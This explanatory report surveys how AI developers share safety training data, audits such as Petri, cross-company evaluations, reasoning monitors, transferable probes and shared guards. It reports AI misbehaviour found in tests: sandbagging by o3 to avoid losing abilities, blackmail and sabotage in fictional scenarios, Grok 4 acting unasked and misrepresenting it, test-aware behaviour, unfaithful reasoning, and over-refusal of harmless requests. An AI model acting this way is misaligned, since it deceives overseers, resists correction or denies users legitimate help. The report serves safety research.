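Lee and colleagues repeated the training with another guard, WildGuard, as the filter, and the results barely changed. For Qwen3-4B, the safety error was 4.86% with WildGuard and 5.05% with Llama Guard. Llama Guard was still the judge, so this check covers only its role as the filter. The filter also rejected few of the larger Qwen models' answers to harmful prompts (0.16% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 12.86% for DeepSeek's smallest model). A second judge for the harm tests would have been more informative than a second filter.

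Most of the models were also small, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, although the method also reduced safety errors from 17.4% to 3.0% on Qwen3-14B and from 19.7% to 5.6% on Qwen3-32B, with almost no change in reasoning. The tests used single harmful prompts and did not cover long conversations or agents using tools. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights could do more damage.

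### Rewriting another model's answers

A developer that already has a rival's refusals could ask its own model to rewrite them. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (February 2026), using s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model built on Qwen2.5. They asked the model to rewrite each piece of the other model's reasoning in its own words, and did the same for each final answer. They kept the original if the rewritten version ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task.

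Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The table shows both measures after training on three shared datasets, with the original answers and rewritten ones.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
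| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the examples recovered about three quarters of the reasoning ability that the model lost with DirectRefusal, whose examples follow a short fixed pattern, but only a fifth of what it lost with STAR-1. The examples' style may have caused most of the loss with DirectRefusal. The loss with STAR-1 probably also came from something that rewriting didn't remove, such as the steps of its reasoning.

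In another experiment, Xie and colleagues held the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% with no examples rewritten to 66.4% with all of them rewritten. This is better evidence for the mismatch explanation than a comparison of different datasets, because the requests and the amount of data stayed the same.

The losses were much larger than those Lee and colleagues saw with the same dataset. Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's reasoning score by 17 points but lowered the score of DeepSeek's 7B model by only one. Xie and colleagues trained all the model's weights in their main experiments, which may explain much of the difference. When they trained only a small set of added weights on DirectRefusal, the original answers had no effect on safety, while the rewritten ones raised it to 98.7% and left reasoning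 intact. It is surprising that the original answers had no effect, because DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers in Lee and colleagues' tests with a similar technique.

A shared dataset may not need many examples to teach refusal. After training on ten examples from STAR-1, the model gave safe answers 98.2% of the time, almost the same as with 1,000. Xie and colleagues conclude that such training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. But the model trained on ten examples answered only 30.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 49.2% after training on the full dataset. With R1-ACT the difference was larger, 43.8% against 81.2%, because the ten examples were all harmful requests while the full set also included harmless ones. The extra examples seem mainly useful for teaching a model when not to refuse.

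### Over-refusal in models that read images

That difficulty is greater when a model has to judge text and an image together. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a basketball game with the text "Shoot!!". One model trained on a teacher's safety reasoning recognised that the word might refer to basketball but refused anyway because it could also be violent.

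The researchers compared a teacher's answers with answers the models wrote themselves, using two multimodal reasoning models, LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision. The teacher's answers came from the Think-in-Safety dataset, and both sets of answers used the same inputs. "Successful attacks" is the share of attack prompts that produced a harmful answer.

| Model and training data | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
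|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, none | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-CoT, teacher's answers | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| LLaVA-CoT, own answers | 1.7% | 55.9% |
| R1-OneVision, none | 60.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-OneVision, teacher's answers | 1.3% | 69.5% |
| R1-OneVision, own answers | 2.6% | 58.7% |

Training models on the teacher's answers and training them on their own answers both stopped nearly all the attacks. Models trained on their own answers refused fewer harmless requests than those trained on the teacher's, but still far more than before any safety training. The teacher therefore caused only part of the over-refusal. Some of it seems to come from safety training itself or from the particular requests in the dataset.

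ThinkSafe's simple instruction was not enough for these models. On LLaVA-CoT, a similar instruction reduced successful attacks from 55.6% to zero when the harmful request was in the text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when it was written inside the image. Yousaf and colleagues had to guide the model first to identify the harm in its reasoning and then to give a final answer that followed from that reasoning. They expect other models may need their own guidance prompts. A developer adopting this method would avoid importing a rival's answers but might have to redo some of the prompt design.

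### Sharing the prompts without the answers

ThinkSafe's results suggest that SafeChain's prompts are more useful to other developers than its answers. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues at Multiverse Computing found something similar in *Safety for Whom?* (2026). They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics, and they reused ThinkSafe's method to generate the refusals.

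Training on refusals alone could make the model far too cautious. In one version, it refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2% before training. The researchers therefore added about 5,000 harmless examples from SafeChain. With SafeChain's original answers, the model refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts in one version of the training set and 25.2% in another. Replacing those answers with Qwen's own answers to almost the same prompts reduced the rates to 5.2% and 4.4%, respectively.

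But harmful answers became slightly more common. López-Ávila and colleagues had also checked Qwen's answers with WildGuard, but not SafeChain's, so some of the improvement could have come from the check. They don't claim to have separated the two causes.

If a developer uses its own model to answer shared prompts, the resulting training data can also have gaps. With one attempt per prompt, Qwen failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the political prompts. Discarding these prompts would remove some of the hardest cases from training. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.2%. The developer might need to borrow a few answers from another model for prompts that its own model still cannot refuse.

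Adopters would also have to check the labels on shared prompts against their own policies, as Meta did when it relabelled Anthropic's red-team prompts.

### Sharing the policy and the recipe

OpenAI's safe-completions training for GPT-5, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), keeps the written policy separate from the answers. For each safety-related prompt, OpenAI adds the policy for that category of risk and tells a reasoning model to consult it. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and another model with access to the policy removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. As in ThinkSafe, the model writes the answers with extra guidance and learns to give them without it.

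A second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that clearly violates the policy earns zero, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.2. A safe overview with useful alternatives might earn 0.7. In a controlled comparison of two otherwise similar OpenAI models, this approach was safer than refusal training on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

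Another developer could follow this recipe with its own model and policy. It would avoid training on OpenAI's answers, but would have to build the models that score safety and helpfulness. Those scorers would strongly influence what its model learned, so two companies could start from the same written policy and end up with models that behave differently.

### Teaching a model the reasons

A written policy may also work better if training explains the reasons for it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested this with fictional situations where Claude could reach a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. In one set of experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time on average.

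The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the AI faced a similar temptation and behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then added instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values when writing the examples, and deleted those instructions before training. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%. Both datasets showed good actions, but the second included more of the reasoning behind them.

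A different dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model as much as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test, and led to better results on a broader audit of its behaviour. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of unethical behaviour was 19%.

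This result complicates the case for self-written answers. A model's ordinary answers most closely match its own distribution, but Claude learned more from answers it had revised against written principles. A close match may help preserve a model's abilities, while the quality of the reasoning determines how much safety it learns. The two results are compatible because ThinkSafe measured mainly refusals, while Anthropic measured choices in long fictional scenarios.

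Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

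Kutasov and colleagues found that, even within one developer's models, training on examples close to a test improved the test score without improving behaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such examples, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

### Whether another developer could use the same constitution

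Kutasov and colleagues experimented only on Claude models. They warn that other companies' base models may respond differently, and that details of Anthropic's training that they have not documented may matter. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of its safety training seems to depend on that name, so a rival that wanted to use Anthropic's documents would probably have to rewrite them around its own model.

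Copyright should not prevent this. OpenAI released its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, under the Creative Commons CC0 dedication in February 2025, and Anthropic did the same with Claude's constitution in January 2026. CC0 places the text in the public domain, so anyone can copy and change it without permission. But the documents change, so an adopter would need to choose a version and decide whether to follow later revisions. *Living constitutions* (2026), for example, compares the version Anthropic used for the first released Claude in 2023 with the one for current models, as background to a proposal for constitutions for sovereign AI models.

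The most useful experiment would train models from several developers on one published constitution, with each model writing its own training answers. None of the studies described here does that. López-Ávila and colleagues reused ThinkSafe's recipe, which shows that one research group can use another's, but both groups applied it to Qwen3-8B.

Anthropic has also released the software behind its experiments with AI agents that look for ways to correct alignment failures. Other developers could use it to search for good training methods and test the results on their own models from the start. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements its agents found last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so other developers would have to check that as well.

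## Petri and other shared auditing and monitoring tools

Auditing and monitoring tools don't change a model's weights, so using one on a rival's model cannot damage its reasoning, as adding another company's refusals can. An audit tests a model in staged situations, usually before release, while a monitor checks its behavior during use. The main limit on sharing these tools is the access they require. Some require only a conversation with the model, while others require the reasoning it writes before answering. Probes require its activations, which outsiders can read only if the weights are open.

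### How a Petri audit works

Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) as open-source software in October 2025. The tester starts by writing a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language the situation to create and the behaviour to look for. A language model called the auditor then plays every part except that of the model being tested, called the target. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write the target's standing instructions, send it messages, invent tools for it and make up their results. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can roll it back and try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception, flattery and power-seeking.

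Suppose the seed calls for a test of whether the target would hide its own mistake. The auditor might invent a company, tell the target that it is the company's accounting assistant, and give it a tool for reading invoices. When the target uses the tool, the auditor returns made-up invoice records showing that the target paid a supplier twice. The auditor then writes as an invented manager and asks whether the accounts are in order.

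The auditor, target and judge exchange only text, so they can come from three different companies. Petri builds on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing language models, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (2025). Inspect handles the work common to most tests, such as sending test cases to a model, running its tools, and recording and scoring the results. A tester can therefore write a test once and run it on several developers' models.

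### Petri's results on rival models

In Petri's first run, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions to audit 14 leading models. The audits produced examples of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and help with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and tested newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each target went through all 181 scenarios twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then judged every transcript, producing 1,086 scores per target.

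Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, with similar results. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic action that nobody had asked for. xAI's Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by acting on its own initiative and then misrepresenting what it had done.

The scores run from 0 to 1, but Anthropic warns that they are mainly useful for comparing models. If 20 of the 181 scenarios gave a model an opportunity to deceive someone, and it did so in 10 of them, its average score would be 0.06, counting each deception as 1 and everything else as 0. If 40 of the 181 scenarios gave it that opportunity, its average would rise to 0.11, even though it deceived at the same rate.

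Comparisons are also difficult because many models can tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better. Anthropic rewrote its seeds to be more realistic and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. Several models also took less unprompted action in the more realistic scenarios. Anthropic thinks some models probably missed the opportunities to misbehave because they had become less obvious.

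Recent Claude models still remarked on being tested much more often than Gemini 3 Pro did. If that awareness improves behaviour, Petri's results may overstate Claude's good behaviour more than Gemini's. Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, tests a model with the real instructions and surrounding software used in a product. This should make tests harder to recognise, but a developer may not have the instructions and software for a rival's product.

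Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute relies heavily on it in testing whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that other companies will regard the tool's results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the institute's red team. There is less evidence that Anthropic's competitors use Petri on their own models. Petri tests of those models would not be enough to show that competitors had adopted it, because Anthropic could run the tests itself.

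### Judges that prefer similar models

Petri's neutrality also depends on the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) examined whether language models give higher scores to models that resemble them. Its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have little else in common. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

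Similarity still had a significant effect after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, even with the best judges, so the fact that a good judge may resemble good models could justify only some of that correlation. The effect was larger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters. It also extended to models outside the judge's own family that behaved like it, so choosing a judge from another company only partly solves the problem.

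Using several judges, as Petri 2.0 does, spreads the bias more evenly among the companies that supply the judges. Suppose four companies' models all deserve a deception score of 0.30, and each judge scores its own company's model 0.06 too low. With a single judge, the model from the judge's company gets 0.24 and the others get 0.30. With judges from three of the companies, each of those companies' models averages 0.28, while the fourth company's model still gets 0.30. xAI was in the fourth company's position, although Anthropic also read Grok 4's transcripts and found the pattern of deception in them.

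Judges can also disagree because they interpret a criterion differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's and GPT-5's grades for the political even-handedness of answers to 250 prompts. The grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Averaging the two grades would have hidden this disagreement, which Anthropic found by reading the answers.

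### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct kind of sharing before Petri's release. In June and early July 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models and would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models rather than the complete products.

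| OpenAI's tests | What they measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model obeys its standing instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude matched or slightly beat o3 |
| Jailbreaks | Whether it resists disguised requests for forbidden content | o3 and o4-mini did better than Claude, partly because of grading errors |
| Hallucination | Whether it invents facts when it cannot search the web | Claude declined up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
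| Scheming | Whether it lies or sabotages work under pressure | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, with almost no difference between the companies |

The hallucination result shows why a single number could mislead. On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. If one model answers all of 100 questions, another answers only 30, and each gets half of its answers right, the first gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, while the second gives 15 of each. Which model a company prefers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in its product.

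Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, puts o3 ahead of Claude Opus 4 on most measures. This result favoured a competitor, so it is hard to attribute to Anthropic's self-interest.

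### Why the comparison was unfair

OpenAI cautioned against broad conclusions because it had developed many of its tests against its own models. In one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI took messages that people had used to make particular OpenAI models fail and replayed them to Claude. Two equally vulnerable models might each fail on 10% of all possible attacks, but mostly on different ones. If testers collect 100 attacks that succeed against the first model and replay them on the second, the second might fail on only about 10 and so look ten times safer.

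OpenAI therefore expected Claude to do well on that test. OpenAI had also developed almost all 13 scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, but the two companies' models schemed at about the same rate. Claude might therefore have done worse on scenarios designed around its own weaknesses, but nobody tested this in the exercise.

Grading errors had the opposite effect. One jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations each, and a model graded the answers. In one example, a landlord who despises babies, old people and people with disabilities asked how to keep them out of his apartments without saying so. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 explained how to screen all tenants by the same legal criteria, but the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. After reviewing many of them, OpenAI concluded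 that they accounted for most of Claude's apparent disadvantage on this test.

The scoring method could magnify such errors because it counted only the most harmful tenth of jailbreak attempts. If a model gives two harmful answers out of 100 and the grader wrongly marks five more as fully harmful, all seven fall among the worst ten, and the model scores 0.3 instead of 0.8. If the score averaged all 100 answers, the same errors would lower it only from 0.98 to 0.93.

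Tests built from one model's failures can miss many of another's, so a rival's tests can reveal problems that a developer's own do not. In one test, models played a mathematics tutor that had to guide students without giving away the answer, while users tried to talk them out of that rule. Sonnet 4 with its reasoning turned off and o3 performed best, but they failed on different prompts. Sonnet resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a claim that a student was blind or had an urgent deadline. It was more easily fooled by claims that the rules had changed during the conversation, which o3 resisted.

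OpenAI found the exercise fairly easy to run but wanted more standard testing software, which Inspect provides. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research have since used shared test environments to look for covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task. They found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and a third developer, Google.

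### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A monitor can catch some deception earlier by reading a model's chain of thought. In one of OpenAI's scheming tests, o3 believed that a high score would lead the testers to remove some of its abilities. It planned its wrong answers one by one in its chain of thought, with notes such as "Q4: purposely wrong". Someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that o3 couldn't answer the questions correctly.

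A shared monitor must be able to understand the reasoning of each model it monitors. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Claude Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even as it deceived. A monitor that learned to look for o3's open admissions could therefore miss deception by Claude. OpenAI published only a few examples of this reasoning, all from artificial situations, so they do not show how often such a monitor would fail.

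The reasoning must also be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determines the answer. In one of the password tests, Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to trick it and reasoned that it should return an empty response. It then revealed the password while explaining this to the user. This looks more like a blunder than deception, but a monitor that read only the reasoning would probably have recorded a successful defence.

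Training can make reasoning less faithful. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may keep cheating and only stop mentioning it. Safety researchers therefore worry when reasoning influences a model's grade in training. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". If two companies treat reasoning differently in training, a monitor that works on one company's models may fail on the other's, even if it can read the reasoning of both.

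Outsiders often cannot check this, because developers of closed models commonly show them only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. A summary may leave out the one sentence that reveals a plan to deceive. A rival could still run a published monitor privately on its own models' full reasoning, but the monitor's maker could not confirm that it worked unless the rival shared the results.

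### What METR learned from withheld examples

Anthropic's own monitoring shows how much can depend on unpublished evidence. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on how it monitors its staff's use of its models. Some of this monitoring automatically reviews past activity, and some blocks actions as they happen. The report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low.

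The evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October 2026, using the internal version of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were strong. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor deciding whether to copy that monitoring would have had only the more favourable public evidence.

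The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions during the publication process.

In November, Anthropic was less open about how much AI was speeding up its own research. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Evidence about monitoring may raise the same problem, since a detailed account of what AI agents did inside a company can reveal how the company works.

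An outside evaluator can get around some of this secrecy by seeing material that competitors would not show each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR says that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies' redactions removed no information important to its conclusions.

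### Moving a probe between networks

Probes read a model's activations directly, so they do not depend on what the model chooses to write. Bakker and Louizos made probes portable by describing each text through its angles to a set of shared examples. Another approach is to learn a map from one model's activations to another's. Researchers run the same prompts through both models, record the activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, and find the matrix *W* and list of numbers *b* that best fit

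*h*₂ ≈ *Wh*₁ + *b*.

A probe built for the second model can then read converted activations from the first. If the probe's weights are *w*, its score is

*w*·(*Wh*₁ + *b*) = (*W*ᵀ*w*)·*h*₁ + *w*·*b*.

The right-hand side is an ordinary probe for the first model, with weights *W*ᵀ*w* and a constant, *w*·*b*, added to every score. For example, suppose *h*₁ is (3, 1). If the map makes the first entry of *h*₂ twice the second entry of *h*₁, and the second entry of *h*₂ the first entry of *h*₁ plus 1, then *h*₂ is (2, 4). A probe for the second model with weights (1, 1) gives a score of 2 + 4 = 6. The equivalent probe for the first model has weights (1, 2) and a constant of 1, and gives the same score, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Fitting the map requires prompts, but they don't have to be labeled as harmful or harmless.

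In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted maps of this kind between two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The smaller model has 2,304 activations at each layer and the larger has 3,584, so *W* contains about 8.3 million numbers. The researchers fitted the map for the base models on 10 million tokens of text.

Bello and colleagues tested the map with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. On most of the multiple-choice tasks, a vector found in the smaller model and converted by the map affected the larger model much as the larger model's own vector did. This is encouraging for probes, which also depend on directions in activation space, but they did not test any probes.

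The two Gemma models also share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and have similar training data. Bello and colleagues left open the question of transfer between model families, for which they considered different tokenizers a major obstacle. They also noted that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues had reported mixed or negative results with maps of this simple form.

In October 2026, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested transfer between model families in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They trained a separate map in each direction between every pair of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 42 maps in all. Earlier methods usually matched each layer with one layer at a similar depth in the other model. The new method, MATCHA, reconstructs each layer from a weighted mixture of the other model's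 layers, with weights that change with the prompt. It then converts the mixture with a matrix and a small neural network, so the full map is more flexible than the affine map *Wh*₁ + *b*.

The maps preserved a lot of information about the prompts. The converted activations were closest to the other model's real activations for the same prompt in 81% to 85% of cases, depending on the models' relative sizes. Sudakov and colleagues then tested hallucination-detection probes on a set of trivia questions. The table shows their AUROC, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Both the linear map and the fixed layer pairing match layers by relative depth, but the fixed pairing uses MATCHA's more flexible conversion.

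| Type of map | Models of similar size | Probe from a smaller model | Probe from a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Fixed layer pairing | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

MATCHA did best in every column, although its lead was within the variation between training runs when the probe came from a smaller model. Even in its best result, the probe would rank a random pair of cases in the wrong order about 31% of the time, which is too often for a monitor that has to work alone. Hallucination probes may be especially hard to transfer, because one model may know a fact that another doesn't. A probe for harmful content might do better, as Bakker and Louizos's did.

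Matching a prompt requires only that its general content survives the conversion, while a probe may depend on a small part of the activations that the map reproduces poorly. A developer would therefore need to test each converted probe on its actual task, even if the map appeared accurate. Maps involving the Gemma model family were consistently worse than the others.

Using these maps between competitors would be harder still. Sudakov and colleagues point out that the method needs internal activations, so it works only with open models or inside the companies that own closed ones. Connecting a Claude probe to a GPT model would require both models' activations on the same prompts. Mapping each of *n* models to every other would also take *n*(*n* − 1) maps, or 380 for 20 models.

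If a developer can get labelled examples, it is simpler to train a new probe on its own model. A map is more useful when such examples are unavailable, but the probe's maker must be willing to share the probe and the activations needed to fit the map.

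## Shared weaknesses in pools of related models

A guard shared by several developers will miss the same prompts at each of them, but they may still have fewer failures overall if it is better than the guards they would have built themselves. Which effect matters more depends on how the harm from several failures adds up, and on how often separate guards would have missed the same prompts anyway.

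### Five developers with one guard or five

Suppose that five developers each run a guard that misses 10% of attacks, and that an attacker sends the same prompt to all five. If the guards' misses are independent, the prompt gets past at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41,

and past all five with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000. If all five developers use the same guard, the prompt gets past every copy or none, so both figures are 10%. The expected number of failures per prompt is 0.5 in either case.

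Someone who wants instructions for growing a pathogen needs an answer from only one company, so separate guards are about four times worse than a shared one in this case. The shared guard is worse when people can tolerate a failure at one company as long as the others still work. For example, if hidden instructions in an email could take over one developer's agents, a hospital could switch to another developer's, unless the same instructions worked there too. In an intermediate case, where security teams could cope with two compromised systems but not three, the chance of at least three being compromised would be 0.9% with separate guards and 10% with a shared one.

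Developers would probably adopt a shared guard only if it was better than their own. If five developers replace independent guards that each miss 10% of attacks with a shared one that misses 5%, the expected number of failures halves and the chance of at least one failure falls from 41% to 5%. But the chance that all five fail also becomes 5%, which is 5,000 times the figure for independent guards. Where a single failure does all the damage, even a shared guard that misses 40% of attacks would be slightly safer than the five independent guards.

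Attackers can also keep trying. If each new prompt has an unrelated 10% chance of success, an attacker needs ten prompts on average to get past the shared guard, and the successful prompt then works at all five companies. Against independent guards, the first success takes 2.4 prompts on average, but getting past all five takes about 22.

### Separate guards also fail together

The figure of one in 100,000 is far too optimistic because it assumes that separately built guards fail independently. Software engineers once made a similar assumption in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program in the hope that their bugs will differ. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson tested this and found that separately written programs can fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard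 for everyone.

The example can include hard inputs by assuming that 5% of attacks defeat every guard and that each guard independently misses enough of the rest to bring its total miss rate to 10%.

| Guards | At least one fails | All five fail | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate and independent, each missing 10% | 41% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| Separate, with half of the misses in common | 28% | 5% | 0.5 |
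| One shared guard that misses 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| One shared guard that misses 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |

Sharing an equally good guard only doubles the chance that all five fail, compared with the second row. Sharing one that misses 5% doesn't increase that chance, and it improves the other two figures. The case against sharing is therefore much weaker if separate guards already have many of the same weaknesses.

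The correlation between any two guards in the second row is 0.47. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a similar figure for language models on other tasks, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.46 between the errors of 15 leading models on a mix of benchmark questions. All 15 were wrong on 3.3% of the questions, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model per provider. Pairwise correlations can therefore badly understate how often all the models fail together. However, the 3.3% is only 16 of 480 questions, and a few errors in the answer key could account for some of them, since models that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

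Using models from different developers may not do much to avoid shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on judging which of two answers was better. Errors by leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A developer that wanted a second opinion might do better with a different kind of model than with a rival's best one, although the open-weight models were less accurate on this test. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

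*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these comparisons, uses multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the second leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often, after adjustment for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Errors may therefore become more alike as models improve.

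This measure doesn't apply directly to guards, because a guard can miss an attack only by labeling it "safe", so two guards that miss the same attack always agree. The important measure for guards is how often both miss the same attack. Researchers also disagree about whether a shared model family matters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors on numerical estimation questions, but pairs of models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs.

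Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of actual safeguards provide more direct evidence, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Among pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard classifier, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association.

### How many inputs it takes to compromise a pool

Correlations describe failures on a given set of prompts, but an attacker chooses the prompts. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together compromise a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models:

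SAR = *k* / *M*,

where *k* is the number of inputs and *M* the size of the pool. A model counts as compromised if at least one of the inputs makes it give a harmful answer. A low SAR means that a few inputs are enough for many models.

Suppose a pool has six models, A to F, and there are three inputs. Input P compromises A, B and C. Input Q compromises D, E and F. Input R compromises B, C, D and E. P and Q together compromise all six models, so the SAR for the whole pool is 2/6, or 0.33. R alone compromises two thirds of the pool, so the SAR for that share is 1/6, or 0.17. If every input compromised only one model, the SAR for the whole pool would be 1.

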